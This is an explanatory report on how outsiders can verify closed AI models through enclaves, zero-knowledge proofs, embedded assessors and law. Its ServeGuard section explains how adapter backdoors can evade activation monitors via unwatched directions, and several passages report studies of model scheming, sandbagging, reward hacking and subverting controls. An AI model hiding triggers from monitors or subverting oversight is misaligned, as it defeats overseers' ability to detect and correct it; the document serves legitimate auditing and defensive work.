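OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early pilot with the UK institute and Anthropic, run on an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. It used an open model as a stand-in for Anthropic's own, which avoided the hardest part, working with proprietary weights. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot with a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* names the evaluators as AVERI, an AI auditing institute, and Singapore's AI safety institute. Neither could see the weights,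 and Google DeepMind could not see their prompts or the model's responses. "Frontier-class" is a generous description of a light model from an older Gemini generation, but the pilot showed that a leading company would put proprietary weights into an enclave for outsiders to test.

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown from encrypting traffic between processor and graphics chip at under 7 per cent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. The largest models are still difficult because they run on many chips at once, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that trusted output from one chip may give an auditor too little information.

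Both parties have to trust the chip maker, and they have to trust the cloud company to prevent physical tampering with the machines. In the August pilot, Google owned the model and ran the cloud, so the evaluators were relying on one part of Google to hide their questions from another.

The August pilot was a black-box test with secret questions and gave nobody access to activations. An approved program could also run a probe inside the enclave and send out its score, but the same arithmetic would apply as for hosted probes, because an enclave hides what happens inside it but doesn't limit what the approved results reveal.

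Ordinary customers could benefit from the signed fingerprint. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft Azure has a service that runs a language model in a protected virtual machine and publishes which versions of the model, software and system prompt it has approved. An insurer with such a service could see when the model changed and restart the count of checked letters.

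### Proving what a secret model did

A zero-knowledge proof convinces an outsider that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A language model's developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights that it can't later match to different ones. It then supplies an answer along with a proof that the committed weights produced it. To make the proof, the developer turns the model's arithmetic into equations. A checking program tests these at random points, where a false equation almost certainly fails. The outsider can run this program without the weights or special hardware.

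Until recently this was far too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026 Anthropic released a much faster prototype called FlashProve, described in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

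| System | Model | Length | Proving time on one GPU | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 7B | One run | 388 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick 400B | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s, averaged over a batch | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | No |

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and that each proof is nearly 19 megabytes and takes a 24-thread computer about 17 seconds to check. For the insurer's thousand test letters, at 1,024 tokens each, that means about 2.6 hours of proving on one H100, 19 gigabytes of downloads and nearly five hours of checking. This is impractical for every letter but practical for an occasional test.

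*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that FlashProve's default proof covers only one token, the most probable continuation of the text. That is enough for a one-word label such as "water" if the model answers at once. It doesn't cover an answer drawn at random, and a model that reasons first may write more than 1,024 tokens before it reaches the label. Solberg's system, also called Sable, proves every token of a reply, including the random draws, but its proofs reveal a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model.

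Both systems also produce proofs about a slightly different model from the one companies run. Commercial servers use floating-point arithmetic, in which rounding can depend on the hardware and on which requests the server processes together. A proof needs exact rules, so both systems replace the model with an integer version. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 32B picks the same most probable token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions, and FlashProve's version of Maverick does so at 91 to 93 per cent. A vendor would have to serve the integer version for its proofs to cover the model that the insurer uses.

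*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by leaving the server unchanged and proving only random samples of its work, with some tolerance for rounding. If half of the computation is wrong, the probability that 105 random samples all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. But under the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. The system can hide the chain of thought and the system prompt, but it cannot yet prove logprobs. In its main test, one proof took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so the system is far from commercial use.

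In principle, a developer could also prove that a hosted probe's score came from the committed model's activations, but none of these systems offers that yet.

A proven test score shows only how a particular model did on a given set of questions and answer key, not whether the questions resemble the insurer's post. A vendor might prove 97 per cent accuracy on a public collection of claim letters that includes no firefighting damage, or one that the model saw in training. The proof would be valid, but the model could still file every letter about damage from the fire brigade's hoses under "water".

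For the insurer, a proof is more useful as a guarantee that the model hasn't changed. If the commitment is the same in June as in March, the 150 letters she checked in March still count towards her 299. She would have to request proofs for randomly chosen letters after receiving the labels. Otherwise the vendor could use the committed model only when it expected a check.

### ServeGuard

Proving one property of a small component takes much less computation than proving a whole calculation. *ServeGuard*, published in September 2026, applies this approach to adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that specialise an existing model. A firm might sell the insurer an adapter that lets an open-weight model sort claim letters, but refuse to show her all of it. She would want to know that it contains no backdoor.

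Dahlem and Vieira (2026) point out in *ServeGuard* that a monitor measures only some directions of an activation, so a backdoor could respond to the others without being detected. One monitor they tested, which covers a single part of GPT-2, misses 640 of 768 directions. Inspecting an adapter's weights doesn't help reveal such a backdoor, because a benign adapter had 88 per cent of its weight in the unmonitored directions and a random one had 91 per cent.

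Their solution is to build the adapter so that it can't read the blind directions at all. An adapter adds B A x to the model's calculation, where x is the activation, A selects what to read and B determines what to write. If the matrix M describes what the monitor sees, the seller constructs A so that

A = C M

for some matrix C. Whenever the monitor sees nothing, M x = 0, and therefore B A x = B C M x = 0. Suppose that x has two entries and the monitor sees only the first, so M = (1, 0). Then A can be (3, 0) or (−2, 0) but never (3, 1), and the adapter ignores the second entry.

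The seller commits to A and C, then proves that A = CM without revealing either. To do this, the seller shows that (A − CM)r = 0 for ten random vectors r, chosen after the commitment. Each entry of r has about 2¹³ possible values, so a false equation passes one test with probability at most 2⁻¹³ and all ten with probability at most 2⁻¹³⁰.

A certificate for one layer took between 6.4 and 48 seconds to produce and at most 0.35 seconds to check. The complete package for GPT-2's 12 layers took 555 seconds. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, adapters that could read only a quarter of the directions kept 98 to 99 per cent of the benefit of unrestricted ones. This held even when the monitored directions were chosen at random, so a buyer can't tell from an adapter's performance whether the seller certified it against a good monitor.

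ServeGuard works only when the base model is public, because the buyer needs it to work out M, so it can't certify anything about GPT-6.2 or Claude. The seller must also reveal B and can hide only A. The certificate covers one of several kinds of weight matrix and assumes that the monitor watches the directions that matter. Dahlem and Vieira built an adapter that passed every check but still reacted seven times as strongly to a trigger phrase as to other text. It passed because it read the trigger in directions the monitor could see, so a buyer would still need a monitor that recognised the trigger there.

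### Choosing an open-weight model instead

With an open-weight model, the insurer can train as many probes as she likes without sending her letters to anyone, and the model stays the same until she replaces it. She doesn't have to trust a developer's score, a chip maker or a proof. Open weights don't help an assessor who has to examine a particular closed model, but a deployer can usually choose which model to use.

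She needs hardware for this and may lose some accuracy. Anthropic compared FlashProve with a normal service that ran Llama 4 Maverick on eight H100s, though smaller models need less. She could instead rent the model from a hosting company, but she would have to trust the company to run the version it advertises. Sable suits that case because open weights are already public, so there is no secret to leak. Solberg estimates that a proof costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, or $64 for a thousand such requests.

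As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest closed ones in general ability. This gap may be much smaller, or absent, on a task as simple as sorting letters. The insurer can measure it by running both models on the same thousand checked letters. Suppose only the closed model is right on 70 of them, and only the open model on another 40. The closed model is 3 percentage points more accurate, with a standard error of √(70 + 40 − 30²/1,000)/1,000, or about 1 point.

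Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, a closed model without a probe had to lead by 7 points to match an open model with a probe. If the closed model led by only 3 points, the insurer could accept more letters automatically by choosing the open model.

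## Letting outside assessors in under confidentiality terms

A developer can let a few outsiders see a model's internals under a confidentiality agreement that limits what they can tell others, whereas secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs keep outsiders away from the internals. Trade-secret law allows this sharing because a secret disclosed under such an agreement is still a secret. But an assessor's findings help the public only if she can publish them, so much of the argument is now about what she may say afterwards.

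### How contracts separate seeing from publishing

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints excerpts from the contracts that outside testers sign. These testers can see things that customers can't, such as the raw chain of thought that several organisations read before OpenAI released GPT-5. OpenAI says this let those organisations identify deliberate underperformance and scheming that might not have been visible anywhere else.

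The contracts define confidential information broadly. It includes the terms of the contract, the testers' own work and what they learn about OpenAI's technology. Testers may still publish research if it isn't commercial, leaves out confidential information and has OpenAI's written approval.

The confidentiality terms also depend on whether OpenAI has released the model. The outputs of an unreleased model are confidential, and so is anything testers discover by using it. Suppose a tester finds in May that an early version of a model lies about its work, and OpenAI releases a later version in June. The May version is still unreleased, so the tester needs OpenAI's permission to describe the finding, even if customers would like to know whether OpenAI fixed the fault. For released models, one excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial results without approval. It also ends most confidentiality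 duties after two years, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets.

OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and testers including METR and Apollo Research have published reports after such a review. The clause that makes the contract's own terms confidential is harder to defend, because it may leave readers of an approved report with no way to know what access the tester asked for and didn't get, or what the tester had to leave out.

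### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Reuters cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

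The companies worried that embedded evaluators, who work inside a company's offices, might take what they learned to a rival. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a ban could make assessors harder to find, because the companies draw on some of the same groups. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, for example, finished eleven weeks of work at Anthropic on 29 October, and OpenAI named it as an assessor on 16 November.

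Another person told Reuters that the information companies guard can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, a company might estimate how much its new training methods have sped up its progress. A rival could use that number to decide whether similar methods are worth pursuing, but any redaction that prevented this would also stop the public from using the number to judge how soon more dangerous models might arrive.

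The companies' promises are consistent with their demands if "editorial control" means only control over conclusions. A company can then remove evidence from a report without changing what it concludes. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes principles that would allow this. OpenAI wants assessors to reach their own conclusions, but developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. The delay makes sense for a working jailbreak, which attackers could use until the developer blocks it. It is harder to justify for a finding that attackers couldn't use.

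### Four groups inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. The terms differ by group.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions for six weeks of work from early December. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in ways its developers didn't intend. Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with raw chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. OpenAI has to approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment,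 but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about internal-only models. If it found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but failed on a newer internal one, it could publish only the finding about released models.

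The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with some power over the company will see what the public can't. The committee can also hear disputes about access and redactions. This is a useful check, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and an insurer can't know what it read or what it did in response.

Apollo Research has a larger team and more time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

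- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them.

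The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. Apollo can publish information from them only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week during training. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitor's records, it can report the gap, subject to redaction. If it finds no record and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what the employee said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company block publication of staff testimony that no record confirms.

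Assessors may not hear much of this testimony. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations.

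METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that METR will set its own priorities within that run and can sample from saved versions of the model. METR will look especially for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed.

Goodfire's assignment is the one most closely related to internal states. Its researchers will use Goodfire's own software to analyse model internals so that they can monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers and that Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work could well make OpenAI's models safer,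 but it isn't designed to give outsiders independent evidence that they are safe.

### Apollo's complaint

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. According to NPR, Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators before it fired him in October, wrote on X that the company was quietly walking back an "awkward overpromise".

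In early December the disagreement with Apollo became public. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, quotes a social media post by Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, who said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" the company intended to give. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued.

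Chen was replying about the initial access, while Meinke had complained about the full scope, so Chen may mean that more access would come later. If it doesn't, Apollo can't do what it set out to do. Records from one part of one model's training might show whether that training rewarded subversion, but they would reveal little about how models behave when OpenAI's staff use them. Nightingale reached a similar conclusion in a memo, though its founder had already criticised the programme in November. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had earlier said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

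Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published in September, had already warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. When Apollo negotiated the pilot, it insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". The 2025 contract excerpts made the terms themselves confidential, so a tester bound by them would have taken a legal risk by complaining as Meinke did.

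### METR's report on Anthropic

METR has already published a report under such terms. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

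According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, so the conclusion depends on Anthropic's records and its researchers' accounts.

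METR included a table of what it had seen but could not describe, such as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These are good examples of the overlap Reuters' source described. METR quotes Anthropic as saying the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Faster competitors would also add to the risk METR was studying, so the company's reason isn't purely commercial. But outsiders can't check whether each redaction was necessary, and according to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

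Other limits came from the process. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also disclosed that one of its team members had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and had declined it. It said a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions.

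Confidential access did correct the public record in one respect. In August Anthropic's public risk report said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible. The public version did not show how close the estimate was to a doubling. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

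### AEF-1 and assurance levels

Reports like METR's are easier to interpret if every assessor discloses the same things about its working conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard is meant for this purpose. It sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, covering the assessor's independence, access and openness about how it did the work. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot. It also intends to list what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

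*Audit Cards* (2025) has a similar aim. It proposes a template and checklist, based on a survey of 25 earlier works on AI evaluation, for recording an assessment's background, design choices and the reasons for them. Developers could add this information to the documents they already publish with a model. OpenAI also thinks the most useful reports specify which claim an evaluation was meant to address. An insurer, for instance, would want to know whether an assessor tested the model alone or with filters that the insurer's own service doesn't include.

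An assessor can honestly disclose the conditions of its access and still have seen too little to justify a conclusion. The auditing proposal that Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026 defines four AI Assurance Levels, which are meant to grade how much confidence an audit can justify, not how safe the model is. At the first level, auditors examine a system for a limited time. At the fourth, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods meant to hold up even if the company tries to deceive them.

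The OpenAI pilots would probably rank low on this scale, because they are short and OpenAI decides which records the assessors see. But the proposal relies on auditors with deep access rather than on full publication, on the grounds that many details about safety and security are legitimately secret and need experts to interpret them. On that view, a heavily redacted report can still be good evidence if the auditors were independent and saw enough.

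### What a redacted report is worth

Much depends on whether readers can tell that something is missing. Suppose that 30 models in 100 have a certain serious fault, and that an assessor finds it in 24 of those 30 and never reports it by mistake. If she publishes everything, 76 of her reports find no fault, and 6 of these are about faulty models. Now suppose that developers can remove half of the faults she finds:

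| Rule | Reports that appear clean | Of these, about faulty models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor publishes everything | 76 | 6 | 8% |
| Developers remove 12 findings silently | 88 | 18 | 20% |
| Developers remove 12 findings, and the assessor marks the gap | 76 | 6 | 8% |

If the assessor can't say that anything was left out, readers can't distinguish an honest clean report from a censored one, so even the honest report loses much of its value. Allowing the assessor to mark where something was left out restores that value without revealing any secret.

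A mark doesn't show that the missing information was damning, because developers also remove ordinary trade secrets from reports on sound models. If 28 of the 70 reports on sound models had the same mark, 12 of the 40 marked reports would be about faulty models. That is 30 per cent, the same share as before any assessment. The 48 unmarked reports that found no fault would still be much more reassuring, since only 6 of them would be about faulty models.

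The real agreements are more favourable to readers than this example. Apollo's terms forbid redacting a finding only because it is unfavourable, and METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Readers of METR's report on Anthropic therefore know what METR concluded and that much of the support is missing. They have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement, and METR's disclosures about payment, conflicts of interest and access help them decide.

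She can also compare the conclusion with the published evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's main analysis of test scores found that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, a range almost as wide. The hidden evidence apparently did not settle the matter, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Publishing it would let others check the reasoning but might not produce a more precise answer.

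METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up is harder to check, because some of the evidence for and against it is secret. Readers should therefore give it less weight, as METR does by calling it substantially uncertain. Summaries can easily lose such qualifications. AP (2026), for example, reported the main finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and left out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

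### A verdict but no signal

The insurer needs a confidence estimate for each of her 10,000 letters to decide which ones to send to a clerk this week. None of these reports would provide that, because each gives a single assessment of a model or a company. The reports could still affect her choice of vendor. For example, Transluce might conclude that OpenAI's tests catch most deception, or Apollo might find no sign that models subvert their controls.

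Outside assessors receive some of the signals that an insurer using the API lacks, including raw chains of thought, but only for a fixed period and under contract, and they can't pass the signals on. If Goodfire found an activation pattern that preceded many wrong answers, OpenAI could build a monitor from it. The insurer could use that monitor only if OpenAI offered its score through the API.

Assessors can test developers' monitors, which helps customers who have to rely on those monitors. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this. An embedded assessor could similarly measure how much less accurate customers' confidence scores are without internal signals,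 so that nobody would have to rely on the developer's own account. The work announced for the four groups at OpenAI covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but does not include such a test.

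## When the law overrides trade secrecy

Embedded assessors see only what a company agrees to show them, but a legislature or a court can compel disclosure. The EU's trade-secret directive leaves laws that require disclosure in force. However, most of these laws give the information to a regulator, a judge or someone already harmed by a decision, and very few would give the insurer's engineer a signal she could use on this morning's letters.

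### The AI Act and its timetable

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Its separate rules for general-purpose models, such as GPT-6.2 and Claude, cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

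The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The regulation did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms.

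| Articles | Who receives something | What they receive | Internal states? | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 15 | Users of high-risk systems | Declared accuracy and known limits | No | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 25 | Companies that build high-risk systems from others' parts | Information and technical access | Possibly | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 53 | Regulators, and companies that build on a general-purpose model | Documentation | No | Since August 2025 |
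| 92 | The European Commission and its experts | Access to a general-purpose model | Probably | Since August 2026 |

Articles 13, 15 and 25 won't help the insurer with her claim letters, even in 2028, because sorting letters by cause of damage isn't on the high-risk list. The list does include risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. Suppose she also wants a tool that sorts life-insurance applicants in the EU into risk bands.

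### Declared accuracy

If someone buys a ready-made high-risk AI tool, Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires its maker to declare the tool's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known circumstances that could change the accuracy and, where applicable, any features that help to explain the output. Neither article requires the maker to provide logprobs, activations or even a confidence score.

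A declared accuracy of 90 per cent covers all applicants, not just the ones she would accept automatically. If she accepted the 60 in every 100 with the highest scores, her error rate among them could be anywhere from zero to 17 per cent. She would learn much more from a reliability curve, and the Act allows one because it doesn't specify which metrics are "relevant". The bodies still writing the technical standards could ask for calibration as well as accuracy.

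### Technical access from suppliers

If she builds the tool herself on a vendor's model, she becomes the "provider" of a high-risk system under the Act and takes on the provider's duties. The vendor becomes her supplier. Article 25 requires them to specify in a written agreement the "necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" that she needs to comply. The July amendments added AI models to the list of things a supplier might provide and made breaches punishable by fines. For a large company, these can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

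This provision is the most likely to get internal signals to a deployer, because it covers technical access as well as documents. Much will depend on the meaning of "necessary". The deployer has to keep the tool accurate and monitor it in use, and could argue that she can't do this properly without logprobs or the score from a hosted probe. The vendor would reply that extra samples or a second model usually do about as well on short answers. Her argument would be stronger for code or for errors that the model repeats every time, if she could show that a probe catches them.

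Article 25 also protects trade secrets. The clause that does so mentions the duties in the article's second and third paragraphs but not the supplier agreement in the fourth. However, the Act's preamble says that suppliers should not have to compromise their trade secrets in these agreements either. A vendor could therefore probably refuse to hand over raw activations. It would have more trouble refusing to provide a score with 20 possible values, because such a score reveals very little about the model.

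When a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider has a related duty to help the customer comply. Under the European Union's new wording, this help includes, where relevant, information on "known limitations and failure modes" and "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". This is close to what a deployer would want, but the duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, which it can do in its terms of use.

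### Documents about general-purpose models

Article 53 is more useful to the insurer today because it applies whether or not her use is high-risk. *Article 113* of the original Act set 2 August 2025 as the start date for the rules on general-purpose models, including Article 53, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

A developer has to prepare two sets of documents. The fuller set describes how the developer trained and tested the model and includes the results of its evaluations. National authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receive this set on request. Companies that build on the model get a shorter set, which covers the model's intended tasks, its input and output formats, its architecture and number of parameters, and the type and origin of its training data.

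The minimum contents of the shorter set are poorly suited to estimating errors, since they include the number of parameters but not evaluation results. The developer must also give its customers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, which might require some test results, but here too it does not have to reveal trade secrets. A developer might therefore try to leave out the model's width, although width is part of the architecture.

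### What regulators can see

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. It can do so when a company's documents aren't enough to judge whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It may demand access through an API or by other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The article doesn't mention weights or activations, but "further appropriate technical means" is probably broad enough to include them. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

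The July amendments gave the AI Office further powers over systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can order the company to provide access and explanations, and during an inspection it can copy records and question staff. An inspector could therefore use staff statements that an embedded assessor such as Apollo Research might not be allowed to publish. But the office can enter premises only within the EU, and the leading American developers do much of their work elsewhere.

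Regulators can't pass on what they learn to the insurer. Article 78, in force since August 2025, requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only the data they strictly need. The AI Office must publish its decisions against companies under the new powers, including the main content and any penalties, but it must take account of confidential information. If the Commission's experts found an activation pattern that preceded wrong answers, the Commission might get the developer to fix the fault, but the insurer would not be told about the pattern.

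### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to significant, fully automated decisions a separate right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of CK, a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had indicated that she could not pay. The company said that a trade secret protected it from telling her more than it already had. According to the Viennese court that referred the case, the information CK had received suggested that her credit was very good.

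That court appointed an expert, who thought CK should get the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that produced each value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice instead held that a complex formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The company has to explain in plain language which of her data it used and how. For a credit profile, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

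A company that believes the information contains a trade secret has to give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's and decides how much the individual may see. The decision can still favor the company, but its claim of secrecy isn't enough on its own to deny access. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket rule.

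This right belongs to the person affected by the decision. If the insurer let the model reject claims without a clerk, a policyholder could ask her how it reached the decision, and she would have to answer. With black-box access, she could delete the sentence about the fire brigade's hoses, send the letter again and see whether the label changed. That would show how different data affect the result, but perhaps not the procedure the model actually followed. She also can't give a court internal information that her vendor has never given her, and the ruling doesn't address that case.

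In 2021, Tschider doubted that explanations of this kind would work for complex AI, because they might be impractical and even a good one would often lack the information needed to judge whether a system is safe or fair. Tschider proposed that companies instead deposit details of their training methods and systems for outside review, combined with black-box testing. That would be more useful than a right to explanations for someone building a monitor, because they could estimate how often the model is wrong from a thousand checked labels but not from an explanation of one rejected claim.

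### Three American cases

American courts have dealt with secret algorithms mainly through due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment by the state. In three well-known cases, they reached different results.

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after reading a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the program's maker kept secret how it weighted the factors. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that he could check the answers and records on which the scores were based and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it required future reports to warn judges that the method was secret and that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population.

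Being able to check the inputs is a weak safeguard. The insurer can read every letter and still not know how often the model mislabels them. The missing validation was more important, and it didn't require access to the trade secret. Researchers could have compared old scores with later convictions, much as the Michigan team compared Epic's scores with patient records.

Houston's school district used secret software from the company SAS to score teachers by their students' test results, and could dismiss those with low scores. In 2017, a federal judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores, which a data-entry mistake or a fault in the code could have distorted, and allowed their due-process claim to go to trial. In the judge's view, if secret scores were incompatible with due process, the proper remedy was to strike down the policy and leave the trade secrets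 alone. The district settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify, and SAS kept its software secret.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure of the source code for TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixture of several people's DNA points to a suspect. Prosecutors in a murder case wanted to use the program, and the defence asked for the code before the hearing on whether the program was reliable enough to use as evidence. The program's maker objected that the code had about 170,000 lines, which would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. The court pointed out that examinations of similar programs had found errors. It gave the defence access under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it.

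Timing helps explain the difference between *Loomis* and *Pickett*. Loomis challenged a sentence he had already received, while Pickett's lawyers asked for the code when a court still had to decide whether to trust the program. The order in *Pickett* shows that a court can protect a trade secret and still let opposing experts examine it.

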